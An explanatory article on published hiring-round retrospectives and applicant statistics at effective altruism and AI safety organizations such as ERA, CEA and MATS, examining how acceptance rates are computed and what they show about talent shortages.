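# Hiring-round retrospectives and applicant statistics in effective altruism and AI safety organizations

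## What organizations publish after a selection round

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its organizations include charity evaluators, grantmakers, research groups and groups that support the movement itself. AI safety organizations try to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Many grew out of EA and still share its funders and job boards. Both kinds of organization hire staff, and some also run training programmes, from bootcamps of about a week to fellowships of several months. They usually get far more applicants than they can take.

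After a hiring or selection round, some organizations publish a *hiring retrospective*, in which the selectors describe how the round went and what they would change. It normally includes a *selection funnel*, the number of applicants remaining after each stage. A common sequence of stages is a written form, then a *work test* (a task resembling the job, which the selectors set and grade), then interviews and reference checks.

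Some organizations publish full retrospectives, which follow one round from advert to offer. Some also publish data posts, which compare numbers across roles without narrating a round. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's groups and events, published one in April 2022. Other figures are public only because somebody asked for them in a comment thread or an interview. In 2026 MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, released a statistical evaluation of its entire selection process.

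### Full retrospectives

ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) covers a summer fellowship for young researchers working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Over 22 days, 556 people submitted 631 applications, as each person could apply in several subject areas. AI governance attracted the most applications (167) and nuclear risk the fewest (51). More than half of all applications arrived within three days of the deadline. Markers gave most of the weight to open questions about motivation, reasoning and subject knowledge, and little to the CV.

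ERA then interviewed 80 applicants for about half an hour each, asking everyone in a subject area the same questions. It weighted the application and interview scores 5:3, because the application form was much longer than the interview. ERA had planned for about 20 fellows, but it liked the applications enough to add remote places and accepted 31 (5% of applications and 39% of interviewees).

Three of its lessons matter most for other selectors:

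- **State the seniority wanted.** Several applicants were under 18, which would have made hiring them legally difficult, and ERA judged others overqualified. It was not wholly persuaded by its own advice here, because people read such descriptions differently and it may be simpler to let everyone apply.
- **Shorten the form, and be honest about its length.** ERA had asked for no more than two hours. Seventeen fellows who answered a survey reported 6.8 hours on average, with a range from 1 to 20. All seventeen had got in, so the average for the whole pool could be quite different.
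- **Have one marker grade one question across all applicants.** A harsh marker is then harsh to everybody, and a strong first answer cannot colour the mark for the second.

ERA also asked whether its interviews were worth doing. Interview scores had some positive correlation with application scores but changed the order of candidates considerably, and ERA took this as a reason to keep the interviews. A commenter replied that the correlation was probably too low because of *range restriction*, the weakening of a correlation when it is measured only among people who have already passed a selection. This seems right, because ERA interviewed only 80 people, the top 13% of applicants, whose application scores were all high. The two scores could be strongly correlated across the whole pool but only weakly among those 80. The changes in order might reflect new information or noise, and only data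 on how the fellows later performed could show which.

Giving What We Can, which promotes giving to effective charities, wrote up its search for a research communicator a month later. About 145 people applied. The organization narrowed them to 24 using short written answers, to 5 using a two-hour work test, and to 2 using an 11-hour work trial. After interviews and references, it made one offer. Reviewers graded anonymized answers question by question and thought this improved their marking.

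The trial was the part the selectors regretted. Eight of its eleven hours came in a single block, at a week's notice, and one of the five candidates withdrew. The selectors had arguably learned more from the much shorter work test. They had told applicants that the first form would take 20 to 60 minutes, but later suspected that many had spent far longer and had benefited from doing so.

The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity with offices in Berlin, published a more quantitative account in 2018. It received 66 applications for two analyst jobs, made two offers and gave a third candidate an extended trial. Every applicant submitted a CV, filled in a 13-question form and took a general mental ability test, a 40-minute set of abstract pattern puzzles. The Foundation concluded that the test predicted performance in later stages better than the form did. Among research candidates, work-test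 scores had a correlation of 0.39 with test scores and −0.51 with form scores. Among operations candidates, the correlations were 0.58 for the test and 0.59 for the form.

This evidence is weak because only about nine research and seven operations candidates were left by the work-test stage, and with nine people a correlation of 0.39 is compatible with no relationship. The Foundation had also selected these candidates on the sum of their form, CV and puzzle scores, so a candidate with a weak form could advance only by scoring well on the other measures. This lowers the correlations between the measures among the remaining candidates, even if the measures agree in the full pool. The Foundation warned that the sample was small and that it could not tell how any of its measures related to job performance.

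The newest full retrospective is Mieux Donner's *From job posting to hire* (2026). Mieux Donner raises money in France for highly effective charities. It advertised four roles to fill two positions. Barbe (2026) explained at the time, in *Mieux Donner is hiring*, that the organization did not know which strategy would bring the most growth and expected the quality of the person to matter more. It received 424 applications. Of the 189 applicants who passed the written form, 163 went on to a long practical task and 27 passed it. Nine reached the final interview, and four cleared the *hiring bar*, the standard below which an organization would rather leave a position unfilled. Mieux Donner hired three of the four, one of them part-time.

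Mieux Donner found almost no correlation between scores on the written application and scores on the practical task. Range restriction is a weaker objection here than at ERA, since 45% of applicants passed the written application. Mieux Donner also called a realistic work sample the best predictor an employer has, but its data don't support a claim that strong. The task predicted who would do well in the rest of the same process, and the new staff had only just been chosen, so their job performance wasn't yet known. The round took about 160 staff hours, or 23 minutes per applicant. The Effective Altruism Foundation had used about 400 hours on 66 people, partly because it was designing a process from scratch.

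### Figures given in answer to a question

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises foundations and charities, gave its best-known applicant figure in a forum thread from about 2021 on whether EA jobs were still hard to get. It regularly received 60 or more applications per offer for roles without management duties, and consistently far fewer for management roles. It saw no real trend in the numbers since 2020, but had the impression that more of the applicants for research and operations roles were highly qualified. Some of the rounds it listed were still running, so it guessed the number of hires for those.

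For its fellowship and internship programme of the same period, Rethink Priorities reported nearly 665 applications and invited 11 people, nine as fellows and two as interns, which is again about 60 applications per place. On its careers page, it tells applicants that its roles are competitive and that a round takes about six weeks after the closing date, but gives no counts.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, disclosed hiring figures after a reader asked, with some irritation, why it kept advertising the same well-paid job year after year. Over the previous two years, each of its junior hiring rounds had drawn thousands of applications and led to three to five hires. It declined to say what share of applicants passed each stage. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, told a prospective applicant that one round of a programme had received roughly 800 applications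 for about 16 places, or 2%.

Carolina Oliveira, then on the staff of ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, described its selection process in an interview with Gergő Gaspar. Each bootcamp draws 130 to 150 applications, and ML4Good interviews about 40 people and selects about 20. It used to choose on the written form alone, but added the 15-minute interview because language models had made written applications harder to assess, especially for motivation. Mieux Donner had the same problem in 2026, when about one in six applications showed signs of unedited AI text. In response, it first ran its questions through the leading models, then set the scoring scale so that a typical ChatGPT reply scored about 5 out of 10.

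In the *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), recruiters from four EA organizations mostly gave advice and described their practices. Answers like these are quick to give and contain little about method. A GiveWell recruiter, for instance, said that applications filled a substantial majority of its roles but gave no figure.

### The MATS evaluation

MATS (2026) contains 31 analyses of application data from five cohorts, written to help design the autumn 2026 round. Each *stream* (a mentor or group of mentors who choose their own fellows) reviewed its own applicants until summer 2026, when MATS introduced a central review. The summer round had 2,203 applicants and 126 offers.

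The evaluation stands out because MATS could compare selection scores with mentors' later ratings of fellows from past cohorts. A standard coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but its scores had a correlation of about zero with the ratings those fellows later received. This held in three cohorts, and the evaluation recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

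Range restriction applies here as well, because mentors rate only the people who were admitted. A coding test that screens out very weak candidates could look useless when judged only on those admitted. The ratings are also coarse. MATS found that the sub-scores mostly move together, as if mentors were recording one overall impression.

### Why they publish, and who copies whom

Most organizations that publish an account of a selection round say they want to inform applicants, help other employers, or both. Giving What We Can wanted to show applicants what the process looked like from the inside and let other organizations avoid its mistakes. The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote for the same two audiences and had listed writing the post among its goals for the round. Mieux Donner wrote only for employers and told applicants that reading its account would probably not help them. Organizations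 can also publish to recruit. Pivotal released *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* while applications to its own AI safety fellowship were open, partly to keep the rate from putting off promising people.

Organizations draw on one another's posts. Giving What We Can credited ERA's retrospective and earlier notes by Aaron Gertler, who had hired a part-time copyeditor for CEA in 2019. Gertler had 183 applicants, interviewed 21, gave 8 a final trial and hired one. A commenter asked where the applicants had come from, which Gertler had not recorded, and recommended the Effective Altruism Foundation's post as the example to follow.

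It is less clear how much employers learn from these retrospectives. The Foundation was already grading question by question in 2018, and ERA drew the same lesson from its own experience in 2023. Gertler regretted the length of a first test with a two-hour limit and estimated that a shorter one might have saved applicants 50 to 100 hours in total. ERA and Giving What We Can later each underestimated how long their own forms would take.

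The table sets the published rounds side by side. The rate is places (or offers, where marked) divided by applications.

| Round | Year | Applications | Places | Rate | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Foundation, two analysts | 2018 | 66 | 2 offers | 3.0% | Later job performance |
| CEA, copyeditor | 2019 | 183 | 1 | 0.5% | Where applicants heard of the job |
| Rethink Priorities, fellows and interns | 2021 | nearly 665 | 11 offers | 1.7% | Numbers at each stage |
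| ERA, summer fellowship | 2023 | 631 | 31 | 4.9% | Offers declined |
| Giving What We Can, research communicator | 2023 | about 145 | 1 | 0.7% | Staff hours |
| GiveWell, junior rounds | 2023 or later | thousands per round | 3 to 5 | under 0.5% | Pass rates by stage |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, one programme | – | about 800 | about 16 | 2% | Numbers at each stage |
| ML4Good, per bootcamp (Gaspar) | about 2025 | 130 to 150 | about 20 | 13–15% | Exact counts for any one bootcamp |
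| MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) | 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% | Offers declined |
| Mieux Donner, four roles | 2026 | 424 | 3 | 0.7% | Exact questions and tasks |

Organizations write up few of their rounds and choose which ones, so the rounds in the table are not a representative sample. The EA Forum's *Hiring* page, an index on the movement's main discussion site, listed more than a hundred posts by April 2025, but only about ten of them report how a particular organization's applicants fared. The rest are mostly job adverts, advice and complaints. Every round in the table ended with somebody getting a place, though readers could learn at least as much from an employer that searched for months and hired nobody.

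## How an acceptance rate is calculated and misread

The rates in the table run from under 0.5% to about 15%, and they do not all measure the same thing. A *hire rate* is the number of people who took up a place divided by the number who applied. An *offer rate* is the number of offers divided by the number who applied. "Acceptance rate" can mean either. The hire rate equals the offer rate times the share of offers that candidates accept, so it is lower whenever anyone declines.

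An organization's acceptance rate depends on whether it divides hires by applicants or applications, and whether it includes all its vacancies or only the ones it filled. ERA accepted 31 fellows, which was 4.9% of applications but 5.6% of applicants, because some people applied more than once. At CEA, similar choices more than doubled the rate.

### Three hire rates from the same vacancies

*Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (West et al., 2022, in *EA Hiring*) presents CEA's data on 12 vacancies from January 2021 to April 2022, about a third of the roles in its records. Commenters argued about the answer to the title's question.

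Seven of the vacancies were full recruitment rounds, which drew about 54 applications each. The other five were "expressions of interest", forms for roles that CEA might want to fill later, which drew about 53 each. CEA hired seven people, all through the full rounds. It hired two people for one role, one each for five others, and nobody for the seventh.

CEA reported a hire rate of 2.4%, which leaves out the round that ended without a hire. A commenter divided the seven hires by all of the roughly 378 applications to the full rounds and got 1.85%. Including the expressions of interest raises the total to about 643 applications and lowers the rate to 1.1%.

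The unfilled role makes such a difference because it drew many applications, roughly 80 to 90 as implied by the gap between 2.4% and 1.85%. CEA came to agree, rightly, that 1.85% was the more useful number, because applicants cannot know in advance whether a round will end in a hire. If employers could leave out failed rounds, one that filled only one of ten roles would look no harder to join than one that filled all ten.

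The 1.1% figure is harder to defend because it treats expressions of interest as failed applications. CEA did little to advertise these forms, made them easy to fill in and warned that the bar was higher. They worked more like a waiting list. When CEA later opened a full round for a product manager, it wrote to everybody who had filled in the form for that role and moved those who were still interested into the round. Counting the forms as failed applications therefore counts some people twice. West later thought the post should have left them out.

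The way rates are combined can also change the result. In one example, two roles attract 100 and 10 applicants, and each ends in one hire. Pooling them gives 2 hires from 110 applicants, or 1.8%, while averaging the two rates, 1% and 10%, gives 5.5%. CEA pooled its figures, which better describes a typical applicant's chances because most applicants are in the larger round.

Even the pooled rate counts applications rather than people. Someone who applied for three CEA roles counts three times, and someone who applied for one role and was hired for another counts as unsuccessful. CEA also asked readers to be careful with any rate based on all applicants, because the pool included incomplete forms and people who showed no familiarity with EA. It hired 4.7% of people who got past the form and 9.5% of those invited to a second stage (both figures again exclude the unfilled role).

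### The product manager round

One of the seven hires was a product manager for the movement's website. Of 52 applicants, 28 had a screening interview, 20 did a trial task, 7 reached a late interview with operations staff, 2 did a work trial and 1 got the job. CEA compared this with a benchmark from Ashby, a recruiting-software company, for product managers at technology firms. It read the benchmark as a 4% hire rate, compared with its own 2%, and concluded that it might be slightly more selective than Ashby's customers.

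The commenter who had calculated the 1.85% thought this badly understated the difference, and preferred offer rates because they show how many applicants could have had the job. Ashby's customers made offers to about 8% of candidates, and half of those offers fell through. CEA made one offer, which the candidate accepted, so its offer rate was 1.9%, about a quarter as high. At the late interview, CEA made an offer to 1 of 7 people, while Ashby's customers made offers to 2 in 5 at the equivalent point. The commenter also thought that, because every CEA offer was accepted, strong candidates probably had few other EA jobs to choose from.

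West, replying for CEA, said that the number of applicants depends heavily on advertising. CEA had since opened a second product manager round, which was listed on job boards outside EA and drew 113 applicants. If CEA hired one person from each round, its acceptance rate would fall from 1.9% to 0.9%, even though its hiring bar had hardly changed and the person hired in the first round would have been a top candidate in the second. West added that none of the first-round finalists had ever held the title of product manager, and doubted that this was normal at technology companies. West attributed the accepted offers to applicants caring more about working at CEA than Ashby's candidates cared about the firms recruiting them.

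West's point about advertising is stronger than the example suggests. When an employer has one vacancy and its first choice accepts, the offer rate is one divided by the number of applicants. That rate contains no information about the standard those applicants had to meet.

The benchmark probably had a different denominator. CEA's comparison table labels Ashby's starting group "Screen", and 48% of that group advanced to the hiring manager. But *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026), Ashby's report on its customers' data, found that only 7% to 8% of applications in 2021 led to any interview. So the benchmark very likely started from people who had already got a first interview. The equivalent group at CEA is the 28 people it screened, and 1 in 28 is 3.6%, almost the same as Ashby's 4%. Offer rates still differ by a factor of two, and that gap comes entirely from candidates turning the technology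 firms down.

An offer rate below 2% still means an applicant's chances are low, as the commenter insisted, whatever the rates at other employers. But it is much weaker evidence that CEA set an unusually high standard.

### Fifty people and five jobs

Another commenter on CEA's post pointed out that acceptance rates can understate people's chances of finding work when they apply for several jobs. Suppose 50 people in EA have a particular skill, five EA jobs require it, and all 50 people apply for all five jobs. Each job goes to one of its 50 applicants, or 2%, but five of the 50 people find work, or 10%. The rate per job is lower because the 50 people submitted 250 applications.

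If P people all apply for the same J jobs and each job goes to a different person, the hire rate per application is 1/P and the share of people who find a job is J/P.

The commenter worried about the 90% who find nothing, and contrasted them with the wider labour market, where the same 50 people might each apply for 50 jobs and all get one. That would be 2,500 applications and 50 hires, which is again 2%. The acceptance rate can therefore be the same whether 90% of the candidates end up without a job or none do.

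The 10% is also only an average. If all five employers want the same qualities, the same few people will top every list, and someone ranked thirtieth gains little by applying to all five. If the employers disagree, or their judgements are noisy, each extra application improves that person's chances.

Employers cannot work out the acceptance rate per person from their own records, because they do not know where else their applicants applied. The commenter suggested using the EA movement's survey to ask how many people want a job at an EA organization but do not have one. In reply, someone proposed counting openings, hires, departures and layoffs instead, as US labour statisticians do, but doubted it would be worth the effort.

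### The MATS summer 2026 funnel

The most detailed recent funnel comes from the 31-part analysis of MATS data, posted online in May 2026. It names no author and is not on MATS's website, but the writer had anonymized records of individual applicants, so they were probably at MATS or working for it. References in the notes to a "project memory" suggest that an AI coding agent did some of the work. The totals are at least plausible, since MATS announced 120 fellows for the summer and the analysis counts 108 people who accepted an offer.

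In stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more *tracks* (broad research areas such as theory or policy). A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and suggested streams for the rest.

In stage 2, language models graded applicants' materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience counted in full if it was directly relevant to the streams the person had applied to, and at 60% if it was distant from them. Roughly the top 600 scorers advanced.

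In stage 3, each stream reviewed its applicants and ranked the ones it wanted. The top-ranked applicants got offers, and the rest of those ranked went on a waiting list.

The 804 people who reached stage 3 include some who came in by other routes. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another part of the analysis, lists 14 people who advanced because they scored in the top 10% on the coding test and 133 whom MATS added based on the language model's stream suggestions.

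The model's suggestions worked better for ruling people out than for picking them. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams almost never ranked applicants the model advised against, but they ranked only about 3% of those it recommended. If mentors read the model's advice before making their lists, that could partly explain why they ranked so few of the applicants it advised against.

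The counts below come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, except the number who accepted, which comes from *Stream–applicant matching*. The last two columns give the offer rate and hire rate, using each row's count as the denominator.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | Offer rate | Hire rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
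| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% | 15.7% | 13.4% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 24.3% | 20.8% |
| Ranked by a stream | 189 | 8.6% | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% | – | 85.7% |
| Accepted | 108 | 4.9% | – | – |

The number of applicants in stage 3 depends on who is counted. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* puts it at 1,059 because it includes everyone who applied to at least one stream, which makes the offer rate 11.9% instead of 15.7%. The analysis does not explain the 255 additional people, but presumably they applied to streams and then missed the stage 2 cut.

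Its commentary also contradicts its own table in places. It puts the share of stage 3 applicants who ended up ranked at about 30%, but 189 out of 804 is 24%. It also describes the theory and compute infrastructure tracks as having higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages. The counts for each track do not support that:

| Track | Applied | Reached stage 3 | Ranked | Offers | Offer rate |
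|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

Compute infrastructure applicants did worse than empirical applicants at every stage. Theory applicants did better than empirical ones at only one stage. Streams ranked 33% of the theory applicants who reached stage 3, compared with 23% of the empirical applicants who did.

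These rates are a poor basis for choosing a track, because applicants could select several and the analysis counts them in each. The track counts add up to 3,465 applicants and 186 offers, although only 2,203 people applied and 126 got offers. A person who selected both theory and empirical work and then joined an empirical stream appears as an offer in both rows. The 5.2% for theory is therefore the chance that someone who selected theory got an offer from any stream. The chance of an offer from a theory stream could be much lower.

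Duplicate applications hardly affect the acceptance rate. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications, including two each from seven people. Repeat applicants across rounds matter more. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer applicants told MATS they had applied before, so anyone who adds up several rounds will count many people more than once.

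West's argument about advertising also applies to MATS. According to the analysis, MATS deliberately recruited more applicants at stage 1 than it needed and relied on the stage 2 score to cut them to a number the streams could review. A smaller campaign would have given a higher offer rate for the same 126 offers.

### What inflates application counts now

Application counts have risen across the labour market since CEA published its data. Perry analysed 109 million applications to Ashby's customers and found that those customers received 291 applications per hire in early 2026, after more than 300 throughout 2025. Perry describes this as triple the early 2021 level of roughly 100, but the report's chart starts at 121, so the rise is closer to 2.4-fold. At 291 applications per hire, 0.34% of applications lead to a hire. An EA organization that hires 1% of its applicants today therefore hires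 a larger share than the average Ashby customer, although the mix of jobs is different.

HR Dive (2026) reported a similar trend from Employ, another recruiting-software firm, whose customers averaged 258 applications per job in 2025, up from 207 the year before. Ashby's figures are per hire, so they are not directly comparable.

Some of the growth comes from applications that took almost no effort. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) described one-click forms and chatbots that apply for people, and quoted an executive at the job site Indeed on the "huge volume of noise" that results. Ashby's customers also reported automated and fraudulent applications. But Ashby's explanation for the growth is weaker evidence than its application counts, because it sells software that detects fraud and helps employers review applications, and it doesn't estimate how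 many applications are fake.

Axios also cited data from Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, indicating that employers are not actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of the jobs they advertise in a typical quarter. Applications for these jobs lower the hire rate just as CEA's expressions of interest did, except that CEA told people what they were applying for.

The trend also depends on whether the count starts at the application or the first interview. Ashby's customers now interview between 3.6% and 4.7% of applications, depending on the type of role, which is about half the share in 2021. Interviewees are somewhat more likely to get an offer than they were in 2021, with 7.3% now reaching one for technical roles and 10.4% for business roles. Even so, an application is much less likely to lead to an offer than it was then.

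Data from MATS give a rough idea of how much AI-written applications could matter. MATS forbids applicants to use language models in their applications unless a particular test allows it. In the summer round, it ran applicants' answers through Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of the 2,104 people whose writing Pangram could check, or 37%, had at least one answer flagged as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use AI to polish their English.

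An applicant whose answer was flagged may still have been serious. On the question with the most data, streams ranked 5.1% of the people whose answer Pangram flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer it judged human. Even if none of the 772 flagged applicants had been serious and none had received an offer, excluding them would raise the offer rate only from 5.7% to 8.8%.

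## What the figures show about shortages of talent

People often cite acceptance rates in the long-running argument about whether EA is short of talent. Applicants who see hundreds of people rejected from every round conclude that the movement has all the talent it needs, while many employers say they cannot fill important roles. Both can be right, because people use "talent bottleneck" for three different problems. An organization may get too few applicants. It may get plenty of applicants but too few above its hiring bar. Or it may get enough good applicants but lack the staff or money to assess, train, manage and pay them.

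Wider advertising helps an organization that gets too few applicants, but it makes things worse for one that can't assess the applicants it already has.

People who argue that talent is not scarce say that each place attracts many applicants and that many of them are good enough. They also assume, without saying so, that employers could put those applicants to work if they chose to.

### The 2025 debate

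In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) reported applying for about 25 EA-aligned roles since January. Most had drawn 300 to 400 applicants, and one, at Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), had drawn more than 1,200. Ball argued that most EA jobs are ordinary work, such as communications or fundraising, which many of those applicants could do well, and that employers could save months by interviewing a few people from a shared directory or a few who had narrowly missed out in earlier hiring rounds. Another commenter, who had three PhDs, had applied for almost 50 positions at 30 organizations without success.

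A recruiter at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, challenged the first premise, arguing that most of the 715 jobs on the charity's job board could not have hundreds of applicants from EA, because perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves part of the movement. Ball replied that the total number of applicants mattered, including those from outside EA, and asked whether any paid job on the board drew few or no applicants. The recruiter didn't know, because only the employers have that data. The recruiter's own five rounds had each drawn between 91 and 137 people. Rethink Priorities' management rounds, which drew far fewer applicants than its other roles, are better evidence that some jobs are less crowded.

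Other replies challenged the second premise. One commenter guessed that over 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were hopeless. Even so, a few hundred serious ones could remain, as Ball pointed out in general terms. Stronger evidence comes from organizations that counted the applicants above their bar. Mieux Donner found four among 424, and MATS's streams ranked 189 out of 2,203.

Lauren, from Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal protection, had data on hard-to-fill jobs. Her organization published 3,000 job adverts from 2021 to 2024 and classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers reposted 18% of the high-impact jobs and 2.5% of the others. A repost suggests that the first advert failed to fill the job, however many people applied. However, the definition of "high-impact" took account of skills already known to be scarce, which would itself raise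 the reposting rate for those jobs. Lauren also agreed with Ball that there were too few high-impact roles for all the talented people who wanted one.

The two sides disagreed most about how much better the best candidate is than the next few. A commenter cited a 2024 survey of EA leaders, whose median estimate of the gap in value between their first and second choices was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball gave this little weight because only seven people had answered. Another commenter doubted that hiring processes were precise enough to find such gaps. If an employer ran the same round five times with different tests and got three or four different winners, the winner of any one round would probably not be far ahead of the runner-up. This is a good reason not to put much effort into separating finalists, but it is weak evidence about whether the fiftieth applicant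 could do the job.

The commenter who cited the survey also said there were tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but far fewer who could develop and carry out a research strategy on their own. If so, Ball and the recruiters could both be right, but about different kinds of jobs.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In 2018, Open Philanthropy recruited generalist research analysts, whose work would include evaluating its past grants and examining how it chose causes to fund. It hired five people, although Muehlhauser writes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organization's aims.

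Open Philanthropy started with a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, and an interview. It then invited 17 people to a three-month in-person trial, and 12 took part. It paid them a salary and promised three months' severance to anyone who did not get an offer. It hired four people after the trial and a fifth without a trial, because that person had done outstandingly well on the work tests. The hire rate was below 5% even among applicants with very strong résumés. Muehlhauser does not give the total number of applicants, so the overall rate is unknown.

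Muehlhauser concluded that Open Philanthropy had a strong applicant pool but was weak at assessing people and putting them to work. Its selectors usually could not tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new to the organization, so it had few training materials and no finished examples.

The tests borrowed from GiveWell seemed fair and reliable but were less relevant to the job. Open Philanthropy's own test, which simulated evaluating a possible grant, may have favored people who already knew particular ideas. The trial was also more stressful for participants than Open Philanthropy had realized, and the organization did not expect to run another on that scale soon.

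In this round, Open Philanthropy had more promising applicants than it could use. But a strong résumé doesn't prove that someone could do the job, and Open Philanthropy did not hire eight of the 12 people in the trial, even though they had passed three work tests. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people turned away could excel at Open Philanthropy in future, which is a weaker claim than that a hundred of them could.

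Of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's work tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks, and none came from cold outreach. Muehlhauser thought that 26% of the 58, and three of the five people hired, would each have had at least a 25% chance of not applying if nobody had personally encouraged them.

Muehlhauser gives no comparable figures for all applicants, so the 90% does not show that applicants from those networks were better. Nearly all applicants may have heard about the job that way. The test that favoured people who knew certain ideas would also have helped insiders. The figures on encouragement matter more here, because they suggest that an employer that receives a great many applications can still miss some of its best candidates.

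### MATS's larger pool and steady ratings

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, gave these figures in a comment on his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The 4.3% is the share of everyone who completed the first stage. Among people who completed every stage, about 7% were accepted.

Kidd cited the falling acceptance rate as evidence that the bar had risen with every cohort. A critic replied that the quality of the typical participant had clearly gone down, and that by the end of the programme half the participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The critic also argued that the acceptance rate would fall if more people were learning to look good to selectors. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had slipped slightly,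 but remembered more very weak participants in the fourth.

The critic is right that the acceptance rate cannot settle this. Mentors' ratings of fellows are more direct evidence, and Kidd said they had consistently risen. The table shows these ratings, out of 10, alongside the number of completed applications. The data come from MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) and its count of its applicant pool.

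| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows rated | Mean rating | Rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 878 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 1,296 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | – | – | – |

The ratings fell in cohort 8, but MATS calls them remarkably stable and takes this as a sign that the applicant pool, rather than the selection method, probably limits the quality of fellows.

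Cohort 10 has no ratings yet, so it is too early to tell whether the 2.5-fold growth in the pool since cohort 7 produced better fellows. Between cohorts 6 and 9, the pool grew by only 9%, which left little growth that could have affected the ratings. Each winter cohort also had a smaller pool and higher ratings than the summer cohort before it.

Some of the growth may come from a change in what MATS counted. The 7% rate for summer 2025 matches the 1,454 completed applications in the table, and the 4.3% rate then implies about 2,400 people at the first stage. The 2,210 for summer 2026 appears to include everyone who finished the first form. If so, the first-stage pool did not grow between those two summers.

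If cohort 10's ratings turn out much like the earlier ones, there will be at least three possible explanations:

- The extra applicants may have been below the bar. MATS would then have had more people to reject but no more good ones to choose from.
- Selection may be too imprecise to benefit from a larger pool. Applications predict later ratings only weakly, so MATS may be missing strong people it already attracts.
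- Mentors may rate fellows against their own expectations, which rise as fellows improve. Mentors also change between cohorts, and the critic suspected that newer ones mainly wanted skill in machine learning.

The second and third explanations also undercut MATS's conclusion that the applicant pool limits quality. MATS could test them by having the same judges score work from several cohorts without knowing which cohort it came from, and by admitting a few applicants from just below the cut-off.

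MATS has become more selective about mentors too. It accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit 80. In Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* (2026), Kidd said that 275 people had applied to mentor in summer 2026 and that MATS had rejected about 80% of them. At least 100 of the people it rejected were above its bar.

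Kidd also said in the interview that mentorship was the main bottleneck in AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with MATS turning away 100 good mentors. The limit at MATS must be the number of fellows it can support, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year to expand. Kidd's claim makes more sense for employers, because a researcher who can guide a fellow for a few months may not have time to manage a new employee for years. In 2025, Kidd estimated that applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers MATS put to work was growing only 1.25-fold.

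### Which roles AI safety employers cannot fill

Employers mostly say they lack people who need little supervision. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The resulting report, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, concludes that AI safety has many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Employers therefore hire only people who can work independently almost at once. Some larger organizations had room for more staff, but their own headcount limits held them back.

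For technical roles, the interviewees most wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. For policy roles, they wanted people who had worked in government. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar needs among another group of hiring managers. They struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk.

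AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organizations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and 6% were open to people early in their careers. A one-day count overrepresents jobs that stay open for a long time, so the senior share of all hiring is probably lower. If senior jobs are overrepresented for that reason, they take longer to fill.

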